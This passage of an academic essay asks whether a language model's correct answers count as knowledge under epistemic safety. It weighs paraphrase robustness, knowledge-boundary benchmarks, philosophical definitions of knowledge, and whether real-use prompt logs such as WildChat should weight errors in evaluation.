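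Varying the prompt also tests for only one kind of luck. Suppose a model's training data contained a single page with someone's birth date, and the page's author nearly mistyped it. The model gives the right date on every prompt, though it could easily have learned the wrong one. This kind of luck doesn't affect safety as defined, because the definition holds the model fixed. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises a different worry by counting a model's correct actions as lucky when its explanations of them are wrong. A model might answer "Canberra" to every wording of a question about Australia's capital and explain each time that a country's largest city is always its capital. If that is why it says "Canberra", the answer is badly grounded however stable it is. If it made up the explanation afterwards, it may still know the capital, just as people often know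 things without being able to say how they learned them.

### One right answer or all of them

Other researchers credit a model with knowing a fact if it answers a single prompt correctly. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) describes an early search for better prompts for eliciting facts. Combining the new prompts raised accuracy by 8%, and the paper concludes that models know more than earlier tests indicated. On this view, a model may fail on one prompt only because the prompt was poorly worded.

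*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) turns the idea into definitions. Let Q be the set of all ways to ask for some fact, let P(a | q) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer a when asked q, and let ε be a threshold above one half. The fact then falls into one of three groups:

- **Prompt-agnostic knowledge:** P(a | q) > ε for every q in Q.
- **Unanswerable knowledge:** P(a | q) < ε for every q in Q.
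- **Prompt-sensitive knowledge:** everything else.

A fact is inside a model's "knowledge boundary" if at least one wording gets the correct answer. If a model answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another, the capital of Australia is inside the boundary, whereas Jacomy and Borra would say that the correct answer was lucky.

If Q includes multiple-choice versions of a question, the weaker standard is too lenient, since a model that always picks the second option would count as knowing the capital. The stronger standard is too strict because it requires success on every possible wording, including ones that are remote on any reasonable account of closeness, such as a Persian translation for a user who speaks only English. Safety falls between the two, requiring success on every wording in the neighbourhood.

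The two standards are compatible if they are used to test different things. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, keeps both. A fact lies within a model's "parametric" boundary if at least one wording elicits it, and within the "outward" boundary if the model answers correctly on every wording in a chosen set. The first standard tests whether the model contains the information at all. A person who can name a capital only after several hints has the information in that sense, but we wouldn't call their first, lucky guess knowledge. The second is a kind of safety test, and its result depends on which wordings the researcher chooses.

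An answer can also change for reasons other than a gap in what the model has learned. *Know2Guess* (2026) warns that testing with a single prompt mixes up stored knowledge with the ability to follow instructions. It therefore compares a standard prompt with three others, one of which forces the model to answer. A false answer to the forced prompt is weak evidence that the original answer wasn't knowledge. If a quiz host tells a contestant to answer even if unsure, a wrong answer doesn't show what the contestant believes. The working assumption would count the model's forced guess as a belief, so there is a reason to leave such prompts out of the neighbourhood unless the user could easily have added the instruction.

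*KScope* (2025) uses five categories instead of an all-or-nothing verdict. For a given question, a model may favour the correct answer alone, a wrong answer alone, several answers including the correct one, several wrong answers, or no answer in particular. This separates Falcon's consistent errors from GPT-4's consistent successes. But Falcon's one success still falls in the same category as GPT-4's, because *KScope* classifies each question separately.

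*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. It treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, and varies the prompt within the limits of its meaning to bring out different views. If the answers disagree "across worlds", the model's answer gets a low credibility score. Credibility comes in degrees and allows for error, so the Falcon case doesn't count against this approach. A user who can't check an answer may find such a score more useful than a verdict about knowledge. Jacomy and Borra's own results support this use of consistency, at least for GPT-4.

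### Five definitions of knowledge

Whether a model has to be right on every paraphrase to know a fact depends partly on what we mean by "know". In *Defining Knowledge*, Constanza Fierro and colleagues adapt five philosophical definitions to language models and discuss how to test for each.

| Definition | The model knows p if… | How one could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p and nothing that conflicts with it | Ask about p and a sample of its consequences |
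| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and its reasons are at least partly open to inspection | Trace p to training data, or ask for reasoning or sources |
| Knowledge as a basic notion (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Find or add a component that stores what is known |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | Look inside the model for the difference between recall and guessing |
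| Predictive success (Austin) | the model probably has coherent true belief in p and in the relevant things that p leads it to believe | Check related facts |

These versions don't always match the philosophers' views. Nozick is better known for the sensitivity condition than for justified true belief. Williamson holds that people can know only what is true, but the definition adapted from him has no such requirement, so a model could "know" a falsehood stored in its knowledge bank. Safety isn't on the list, although Williamson is one of its main defenders.

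None of the five definitions mentions paraphrase, but the first and last cover it through entailment. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" entails "The city which is the capital of Germany is called Berlin", so a model that completes the second sentence with "Hamburg" fails to believe something that follows from the first sentence. *Defining Knowledge* uses this pair to show why a single correct completion is weak evidence. Strictly, the two sentences express the same proposition, so the entailment requirement matters only if we test the model's belief in each sentence separately, as the experiments do.

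Coherent true belief requires far more than stability under paraphrase. Every logical truth follows from every proposition, so to know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a model would have to believe every logical truth, however complicated, which no person does. In practice, researchers who use this definition test only a few consequences.

Predictive success is more realistic because it counts only relevant consequences and allows for some failures. But *Defining Knowledge* leaves open whether the consequences must be relevant to p itself or to a task that the model is supposed to perform. Deciding which consequences are relevant is much like choosing a neighbourhood of nearby worlds. Predictive success also depends on answers to questions other than the original one. For example, the paper asks whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that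 he lives in Miami. A mistake about where he lives would not count against safety when safety is tied to the original question.

The other three definitions don't require correct answers across paraphrases, although stability can be evidence that a model meets them. Jacomy and Borra use stability as the justification in justified true belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) instead looks for justification in the evidence that a prompt supplies. It reports that models were confident and accurate when they received good evidence, but that irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy. Lower accuracy may make an answer unsafe, but lower confidence doesn't if the answer stays the same.

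Researchers sometimes use two different standards for knowledge within a single study. According to *Defining Knowledge*, this often happens in work on editing facts inside a model. Researchers take one correct completion to show that the model knew the old fact, but they count the new fact as learned only if the model also answers paraphrases correctly. By the second standard, the model may never have known some of the old facts.

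### What a survey can settle

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge, and the researchers think this largely explains why they also disagreed about when language models can be said to know something. If so, a philosopher and a computer scientist could agree on all the facts about the same 32 answers from GPT-4 and still disagree about whether the model knows something.

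The result is a good reason for a paper to state which definition of knowledge it uses. It helps little in deciding which prompts are close, because people can agree that knowledge is justified true belief, or even that it requires safety, and still disagree about whether swapping "exact" for "precise" produces a nearby prompt.

A more useful survey could show people a correct answer together with the same model's false answer to another prompt, and ask whether the model knew the first time. If nearly everyone agreed about some of the pairs, researchers would have the clear cases that Lewis and Bogardus recommend starting from, and could reject any similarity ordering that conflicted with them. But respondents might disagree about the other pairs, and they might misjudge how easily a user could have sent the second prompt, which is partly a factual matter. Lyons also objected to a similar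 use of ordinary judgements, because how people decide whether a belief is justified needn't be what makes it justified.

### Stability inside the model

Verdicts based on a model's answers assume that those answers are good evidence of what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt this. We can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect everything that happens inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth. This representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output.

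In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of ten open models. They then altered the statements with typing errors, extra punctuation, unusual word order or translation, and trained new classifiers on the altered versions. For Llama 3.1 8B and a set of simple statements, the classifiers ranked a true statement above a false one at least 96% of the time before the statements were altered, but did worse as the statements became less like ordinary text. The same happened with questions that the model had answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is itself brittle, apart from any trouble it has using that knowledge.

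That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The score describes a whole set of statements, so it doesn't show whether the model knew any particular one. A classifier may also detect a difference that the model doesn't use, and by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, losing that difference needn't change what the model believes. The alterations are also odd candidates for nearby possible worlds. Haller and colleagues added extra punctuation to make the text unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that users are unlikely to produce it. They measured unfamiliarity by how improbable the text was according to the model. Translation into French or Spanish hardly increased unfamiliarity but did more damage than its unfamiliarity would predict, so this measure would put some of the most harmful changes among the closest.

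Dies and colleagues measure the stability of a belief without rewording it. They estimate how probable the model finds a statement P given each other statement x that it doesn't reject, and count how often P remains a belief:

> stability of P = share of the statements x for which Pr(P | x) stays above the model's threshold for belief

If a model believes that Oslo is in Norway but hasn't ruled out Sweden, that belief may be less stable than an equally confident belief that Paris is in France. In 12 models, average stability was typically higher for the locations of cities (0.88) than for the uses of medicines (0.71). When researchers challenged the models in conversation, the less stable of two equally probable beliefs usually changed more.

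This measures belief, so a false belief can score as well as a true one. It also replaces the choice of prompts with a choice of statements. Every statement x has the same weight, so when the belief is about Oslo, "Oslo is in Sweden" counts no more than a remark about Lima. Adding a thousand statements about South American cities to the list could make the belief look more stable, even though the model would be as unsure about Sweden as before.

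## Whether real use should set the weights

Dies and colleagues gave every statement the same weight. Anyone who tests a model on varied prompts has to decide how much an error on each prompt counts in judging whether an answer is safe. One proposal is to weight errors by the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use. An error after a common typo would then count for more than an error after five quotation marks.

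### What people type

The best-known public record of real prompts is WildChat, which also supplied the random conversations in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The first release contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one has 4.7 million.

Few of these prompts are questions with a single right answer. WildChat's creators examined 1,000 random prompts and put 61.9% under assistance and creative writing and only 6.3% under factual information, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). At that rate, a million conversations would contain about 63,000 factual requests on all subjects, so perhaps hardly any ask for the capital of Australia.

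This is a serious limitation, because we need to know how people would ask one particular question. If q is the question and f is a prompt that asks it, the relevant weight is:

> w(f) = P(the user sends f | the user wants the answer to q)

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, use a distribution of this sort to define a question's "accessibility", the chance that a model succeeds on a wording drawn at random from the reasonable ways to ask it. They point out that the true distribution is generally unknown, so they had a model write at least five wordings of each question and weighted them equally.

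Raw counts from a log can also give automated prompts too much weight. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat and kept at most five prompts from any group with the same first 100 characters. Without a limit like this, one program that sent the same template 10,000 times would outweigh thousands of people.

Several figures for typing errors come from outside chat logs. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight of the prompts that developers write into their software contains a typo. *Question Answering for Complex Electronic Health Records Database using Unified Encoder-Decoder Architecture* (2021) cites a 2004 finding that people make 10–15% spelling errors in search queries. In *NoiseQA* (2021), three people retyped a set of questions, and 51.6% of the results differed from the original by at least one character,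 while 25.7% differed by two or more. Copying someone else's text differs from writing a prompt, but the figures suggest that almost anyone who types a question could easily make a slip or two, which is far fewer errors than Brittlebench's default setting adds.

People also seem to write less carefully to a chatbot than to a person. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to language models. *WildChat* (2024) gives examples of prompts that are ambiguous, misspelled or partly in a second language, such as a Chinese question that uses the English word "introduction". Paraphrases written by a language model are unlikely to have these features.

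Option lists are probably rare in chat. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) notes that multiple-choice tasks make up 32% to 79% of three prominent sets of tests, and estimates that only 7.2% of requests in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations ask for an evaluation or a comparison. Neither figure directly measures how common option lists are in chat, since a request to compare two phones may not list options and a student may paste in a whole quiz.

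As for long contexts, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives an average prompt length of 499 tokens for WildBench, a benchmark taken from WildChat, and 92 for the older MT-Bench. *WildBench* (2024) reports that more than a fifth of its conversations have several turns. WildBench selects challenging tasks, so it may overstate how long ordinary prompts are. Even 499 tokens is less than 2% of the 30,000 that Du and colleagues added to their problems.

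The most direct evidence about alternative wordings comes from people who edit and resend a prompt. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, grouped WildChat's story prompts by shared text and reconstructed 24,291 trees of edits. By their labels, about 15% of the edits changed only the wording, and most of the rest changed the plot, the characters or the instructions. Each edited prompt is clearly one the user could easily have sent, because the user did send it. But stories have no right answer, and people often edit after seeing a reply they dislike. If factual prompts follow a similar pattern, many of the prompts a user could most easily have sent instead contain a different question and so fall outside N(x).

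Logs also leave out the drafts that users deleted, which may be the closest alternatives. Logs rarely show what a user meant, so researchers have to guess whether two prompts are the same request. Public logs cover only people who agreed to publication, and analyses of them often cover even fewer. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) warns that its findings from non-professional users writing in English may not hold for experts or for other languages. It also treats system prompts, which developers write to govern a whole conversation, as a separate case.

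### How much prompts differ between groups

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, divided WildChat's prompts into twelve periods, nine regions (California, Paris and Tokyo among them) and eight groups of users, defined by how early people joined and how much they wrote. They compared these collections using MAUVE, a measure that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. Pairs of random samples scored 0.96. The average was 0.61 between groups of users, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between regions. One of their examples from Paris is in French, although they meant to use only English prompts, so language may explain part of the regional difference.

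They then trained three small models on prompts and replies from one collection and tested them on prompts from another. In each of 192 such pairings, GPT-4o compared the model's replies with those of a second model trained on prompts like the ones in the test. It preferred the second model's replies in 73% of comparisons on average. That figure was 87% when the two collections came from different groups of users and 88% when they came from different regions. It was only 44% when they came from different periods, with the first model's replies preferred in 37%. The training data for different periods overlapped, which probably helped narrow that gap.

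A 73% loss rate does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%, because a reply can lose a comparison to one that is only slightly better, even if it contains nothing false. Heavy users often repeat templates, so the rival may also have trained on prompts almost identical to those in the test. Seegmiller and Preum therefore give good evidence that real prompts vary greatly from group to group, but little evidence about how often changing a prompt makes an answer false.

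### When real people ask the questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) comes closer to measuring wrong answers. Paid participants answered MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning (396 in total) by chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both now old. They could write whatever they liked and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also gave each question directly to the models.

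When a model had to reply with a single letter, as benchmarks often require, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average. The difference was 10 points when the model could reply freely. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, but people using Llama did no worse than Llama alone, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they tried the question themselves first.

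A model's accuracy on individual questions was also a poor predictor of the accuracy of people using that model. The correlation was about 0.45, and Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been at least 0.88 if both sets of accuracies had come from the same distribution.

Some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to safety, because the study scored the participant's final answer. A participant might leave out part of a problem, so the model answers a different question, or might reject a correct reply. To apply the definition of safety, someone would have to read the conversations and keep only the messages in which the participant asked q.

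Real coding requests can leave out a lot. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests from real users with 1,229 benchmark problems. It classed 88% of the real requests as having very little information, like "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems. It infers that benchmarks probably overestimate how well models do in practice. That is plausible, but a model that fails because it lacks information hasn't necessarily given a false answer to a fuller version of the request.

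### The case for weighting by use

Safety depends on what could easily have happened, and records of use show what often happens. If a quarter of the people who ask a question mistype it, someone who typed it correctly could easily have mistyped it too. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio discuss a principle that supports this inference, namely that if something has a high chance of happening, it happens in some close world. They point out that if a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, it is hard to deny that it could easily break down.

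Frequency also avoids a fault of measuring closeness by the model's internal representations, which tends to exclude the prompts that the model handles badly. People make typing errors whether or not the model copes with them. (They may learn to avoid wordings that fail, but that takes time and they have to notice the failure.)

The simplest way to use the deployment distribution is to take an average. Let eₖ be the share of prompts of kind k on which the model gives a false answer to the question, and let wₖ be the share of real prompts that are of that kind:

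> weighted error = Σₖ wₖeₖ

Suppose a model answers a user's question correctly but gives a false answer to 1% of paraphrases of the question, 6% of versions with typos, 10% of versions with reordered options and 20% of versions with distractors. The table shows the model's weighted error in three kinds of use. All the numbers are invented.

| Use | Paraphrases | Typing errors | Reordered options | Distractors | Weighted error |
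|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 70% | 25% | 0% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Exam marking | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Document work | 30% | 5% | 0% | 65% | 13.6% |

For consumer chat, the weighted error is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.2%. If we tolerate a weighted error of up to 5%, the answer is safe in consumer chat and unsafe in the other two kinds of use. On the strict version of safety, any nearby error defeats knowledge, so it matters only whether a weight is zero. The answer is then unsafe in all three, because each kind of use includes prompts that the model gets wrong.

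Even with a limit of 5%, small risks add up. If a consumer asked the question 20 times, each time with a fresh prompt drawn from this distribution, the chance of at least one false answer would be 1 − 0.968²⁰, or about 48%. Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. When Faghih and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and two answers to different wordings did so 17.2% of the time.

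### Rare but close

The main philosophical objection is that a rare event can still be one that could easily have happened. Ann has one of a million tickets in a fair lottery that has already been drawn, but she hasn't seen the result. She believes that her ticket lost, purely because of the odds, and she is right. Many philosophers deny that she knows it lost, though she had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If she had read the result in a newspaper, most of us would say that she knew, even if newspapers print wrong numbers more often than that.

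Pritchard explains the difference by how close the possible worlds are to ours. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) summarises his view that a belief can be unsafe even if it is extremely unlikely to be false. Ann's ticket wins in a world very like ours, where a few balls fall differently. The Philosophers' Magazine makes the same point with a lottery in which the winner's head explodes, so that your head almost certainly won't explode but easily could.

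In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) describe this as a dispute between two conceptions of risk, one based on how probable an event is and the other on how close it is. Pritchard applies the second to criminal trials, arguing that a defendant can face an unacceptable risk of wrongful conviction even if the probability is very low.

In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson argues that a low risk of error isn't enough for knowledge, because small risks add up. Suppose someone believes 100 independent things, each with a 1% risk of error. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If knowledge required only a low risk, the person could know each one, correctly deduce that all of them are true, and still not know that they all are. Williamson wants competent deduction to extend our knowledge, so he bases safety on truth in every close world. If each belief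 is true in every close world, so is their conjunction, however improbable it is. He accepts that in extreme cases people can therefore know things that were objectively unlikely.

The weighted rule has the problem that Williamson wants to avoid. Suppose a model's answers about the capitals of Australia and New Zealand each have a weighted error of 3.2%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 6.3%. If the error limit is 5%, the rule counts the model as knowing each answer but not their conjunction.

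The lottery case suggests that some very unusual wordings are close. Perhaps only one user in a million would ask for Australia's "seat of government city", but a user would only have to think of a different phrase to do so. The weighted rule would give an error on that prompt almost no weight.

A defender of weights can reply that the verdict on Ann is controversial. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* argues that closeness has no advantage over probability here. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider a version of safety that allows errors in a few close worlds. It implies that people can know a losing ticket will lose, and they say perhaps we should welcome this. They find it "desperately difficult" to explain why we couldn't know this when much of our supposed knowledge carries similar risks.

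But they also show a problem with the tolerant version. A pyromaniac strikes a dry match of a brand that has always lit for her, and believes that it will light. Friction can't light this particular match, but a burst of rare radiation does. Her belief is true in most close worlds, where the match lights normally, so the tolerant version counts it as safe, even though she was right by the kind of luck that safety should exclude.

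The two sides can still agree to treat frequency in the logs as a reason to include prompts in the neighbourhood, without excluding others just because they are rare. If the principle about high chances is right, a kind of prompt that the user was likely to send is close. The principle implies nothing about kinds that the user was unlikely to send.

Even this limited use of frequency requires us to group prompts. Suppose a user might have asked a question in any of 1,000 wordings, each with a 0.1% chance. If we excluded every individually unlikely wording, we would exclude everything the user could have sent. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio raise a similar puzzle about marbles. Any one marble is very unlikely to tunnel through the floor, but if enough people drop marbles, there is a high chance that at least one will. The principle about high chances then implies that some close world contains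 a tunnelling marble, and that someone in that world has a false belief about where their marble will land.

### When the customers change

Suppose the company behind the consumer chatbot signs up some law firms, which paste long contracts into their prompts. Distractors rise from 5% to 15% of all prompts, and paraphrases fall from 70% to 60%. This raises the weighted error to 5.1%, just over the limit. When someone at home asks for the capital of Australia, the model still answers "Canberra", but it no longer counts as knowing this, though it would again if the law firms left.

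This seems wrong for the same reason it would be odd if my knowledge of where my marble will land depended on how many strangers were dropping marbles. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think such facts about other people should not affect what I know.

The fake barns around Henry matter because he could easily have looked at one. One could argue that a model's users are likewise part of its surroundings, but the person at home could not easily have sent a law firm's prompt. The comparison works better if the company adds a button that lets everyone attach documents, because the person at home could then easily attach one.

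Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio discuss defining closeness around a particular subject. My belief about my marble is then safe as long as things couldn't easily have gone wrong for me, whatever happens to other people's marbles. This doesn't exclude other users' prompts if the subject is a language model, because the same model answers the law firms and the person at home. They also consider defining closeness around a single episode of belief. For a model, that would be one answer in one conversation, which makes the law firms' prompts irrelevant.

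They say the likely drawback is that knowing several things no longer guarantees being in a position to know their conjunction, since the conjunction is a separate belief with its own close worlds. Williamson wanted to keep that guarantee. Losing it seems less bad than making the model's knowledge of the capital depend on strangers' contracts.

### Whose use counts

"Real use" can mean all use of a model, or its use in one product, in one country, by one person or at one moment. Suppose a company sells the model for all three purposes in the table, and 90% of its prompts come from consumer chat, 5% from exam marking and 5% from document work. The weighted error rate over all its prompts is 4.0%, so the answer passes the 5% limit for everyone, including people doing document work, whose error rate is 13.6%. If we calculate the error rate for each product separately, only consumer chat passes.

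This is the generality problem again, because a single prompt belongs to many distributions, just as a single belief belongs to many types of process, and the verdict depends on which one we choose. The choice matters in practice, since prompts from different regions had little resemblance to one another in Seegmiller and Preum's data. *How To Do Things With Prompts* found that even its main results reversed in a preliminary sample connected with an online community that discusses prompt writing.

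Our purpose can settle which distribution of prompts to use when we're deciding whether to buy a model, but not when we're asking what the model knows. A hospital choosing a model should look at the prompts its own staff send. But if those prompts also determined what the model knows, two hospitals with different staff could examine the same answer in the same conversation, and one would have to say that the model knew it while the other said that it didn't.

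Sometimes we can avoid the choice. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it, so if the model's error rate is below 5% on every kind of prompt, it passes whatever the weights, and if it is above 5% on every kind, it fails. The weights matter only when some rates are below the limit and others above it, as in the invented example, where they range from 1% to 20%.

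Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test each kind of change separately in this way. They study reward models, which score other models' replies during training, under ten kinds of disturbance, such as typing errors and changes of format. A reward model fails on one of these if its confidence in the better reply drops by an amount that is both statistically significant and larger than the user will tolerate. Real use therefore affects how strict the test is, but not how much each kind of prompt counts. Because the results are separate, readers can apply their own weights or none. The method measures average confidence, so a reward model could pass and still make new errors on some prompts.

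### The person asking

An average over many people may not describe any of them, and an average over many questions may not describe any of the questions. Suppose one model gives a false answer to 3.2% of the wordings of every question. Another gives a false answer to every wording of 3.2% of the questions and never errs on the rest. Both have the same average error rate. But if all the wordings are nearby, then on the strict version of safety, all of the second model's correct answers are safe and none of the first model's are.

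Real models differ in this way. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success over different wordings was within two percentage points. In 53% of the pairs, one model did better when one success in five wordings was enough, and the other did better when all five had to succeed. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead when all five wordings had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. When Buijsman asked which cases a reliability score should cover, he rejected typical inputs because of a similar worry that poor results in one group would lower the score for another.

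We can meet this objection by considering which prompts this particular user could easily have sent to ask this question. People seem to have their own habits of phrasing. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations and separated how they phrased requests from what they wanted done. Most settled into a limited set of phrasings within a few conversations, and patterns from their early prompts were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. A wording that comes naturally to one user may therefore be quite unlikely for another.

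The public logs can't supply a neighbourhood for each user, however. Zhu and colleagues' data exclude direct requests for information, such as asking who a country's prime minister is, and the median user had only eight conversations. Zhu and colleagues also identified users by anonymised internet addresses, which Deshmukh and colleagues consider unreliable because they often found closely related prompts under different addresses and suspected that a single person had been switching networks. A company with user accounts could track each user more reliably, but even a long history omits the prompts that a person might have sent but didn't.

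Strong habits also cause a problem of principle. Suppose a program always asks "What is the capital of [country]?" and fills in the name. If we consider only the prompts it could easily send about Australia, N(x) contains only one prompt, so any correct answer is safe. A model that fails on every other wording would count as knowing the capital whenever this program asked, much as it did when a hidden filter replaced every bad wording with a good one.

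The programmer might easily have written a different template. Developers' prompts often contain typos, and *PromptSet* found that a large portion also have stray spaces or line breaks at the ends. But considering other templates means going back to before the program existed, and the user's habits also began with choices that could have gone differently. How easily something could have been different doesn't tell us how far back to go. If we go back far enough to include the programmer's other options, we should also include other phrasings that a habitual user might easily have adopted.

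### Three ways to treat real use

Researchers can weight errors by use, let use decide only which prompts belong to the neighbourhood, or ignore use. The table applies each rule to the invented example. For the last two rules, it gives every included kind of prompt the same weight so that we can compare the results with a 5% limit.

| Rule | Consumer chat | Exam marking | Document work |
|---|---|---|---|
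| Weight errors by use | 3.2% | 8.2% | 13.6% |
| Use decides membership only | 9.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Ignore use | 9.25% | 9.25% | 9.25% |

If the weights ignore real use, other researchers can repeat the test without private logs, and every model gets the same prompts. Xie and colleagues ignored real use when they wrote ten variants of each instruction in five styles and averaged the scores. A variant padded with unrelated history or fiction counted as much as a plain paraphrase, although they wanted their variants to reflect the diversity of real users' prompts.

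Equal weights still depend on how the researcher divides the variations into categories. If someone splits distractors into jokes and remarks about relatives, and the model errs on 20% of each, the average in the bottom row rises from 9.25% to 11.4%, though the model hasn't changed. Under the strict version of safety, equal weighting doesn't affect the result, because a single error is enough to defeat knowledge whatever its weight. But if use is ignored, that error can come from a string of characters that nobody would type.

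Weighting by use is the best of the three for predicting how often people will receive false answers, which is mostly what a company or a hospital needs to know. But it is a poor account of safety. If few other people send a certain kind of prompt, it can count an answer as safe even though an error could very easily have happened. It can also count an answer as unsafe because of the prompts that strangers send.

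Using real prompts only to decide which variations count as nearby, and not to weight them, fits the definition of safety better. Suppose a model errs only when someone reorders the answer options. Its answers are safe in consumer chat and document work, where nobody lists options, but unsafe in exam marking. If we ignored use, they would be unsafe everywhere. The rule also takes a user's own habits into account without letting many successes on common prompts cancel out a failure on a less common one.

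The rule's weak point is its cut-off. In the example, distractors make up 5% of consumer chat. If a kind of prompt had to reach 10% to belong, distractors would be excluded, and the figure for consumer chat would fall from 9.0% to 3.5%. We can't work out the right cut-off from logs, and the lottery case suggests that there shouldn't be one. A better version of the rule would add prompts to the neighbourhood if they are common, but never remove them just for being rare. An unusual synonym would then belong if it could just as easily have occurred to the user. A question with five quotation marks at each end would still not belong for someone typing by hand, because hardly anything could lead that person to add them.
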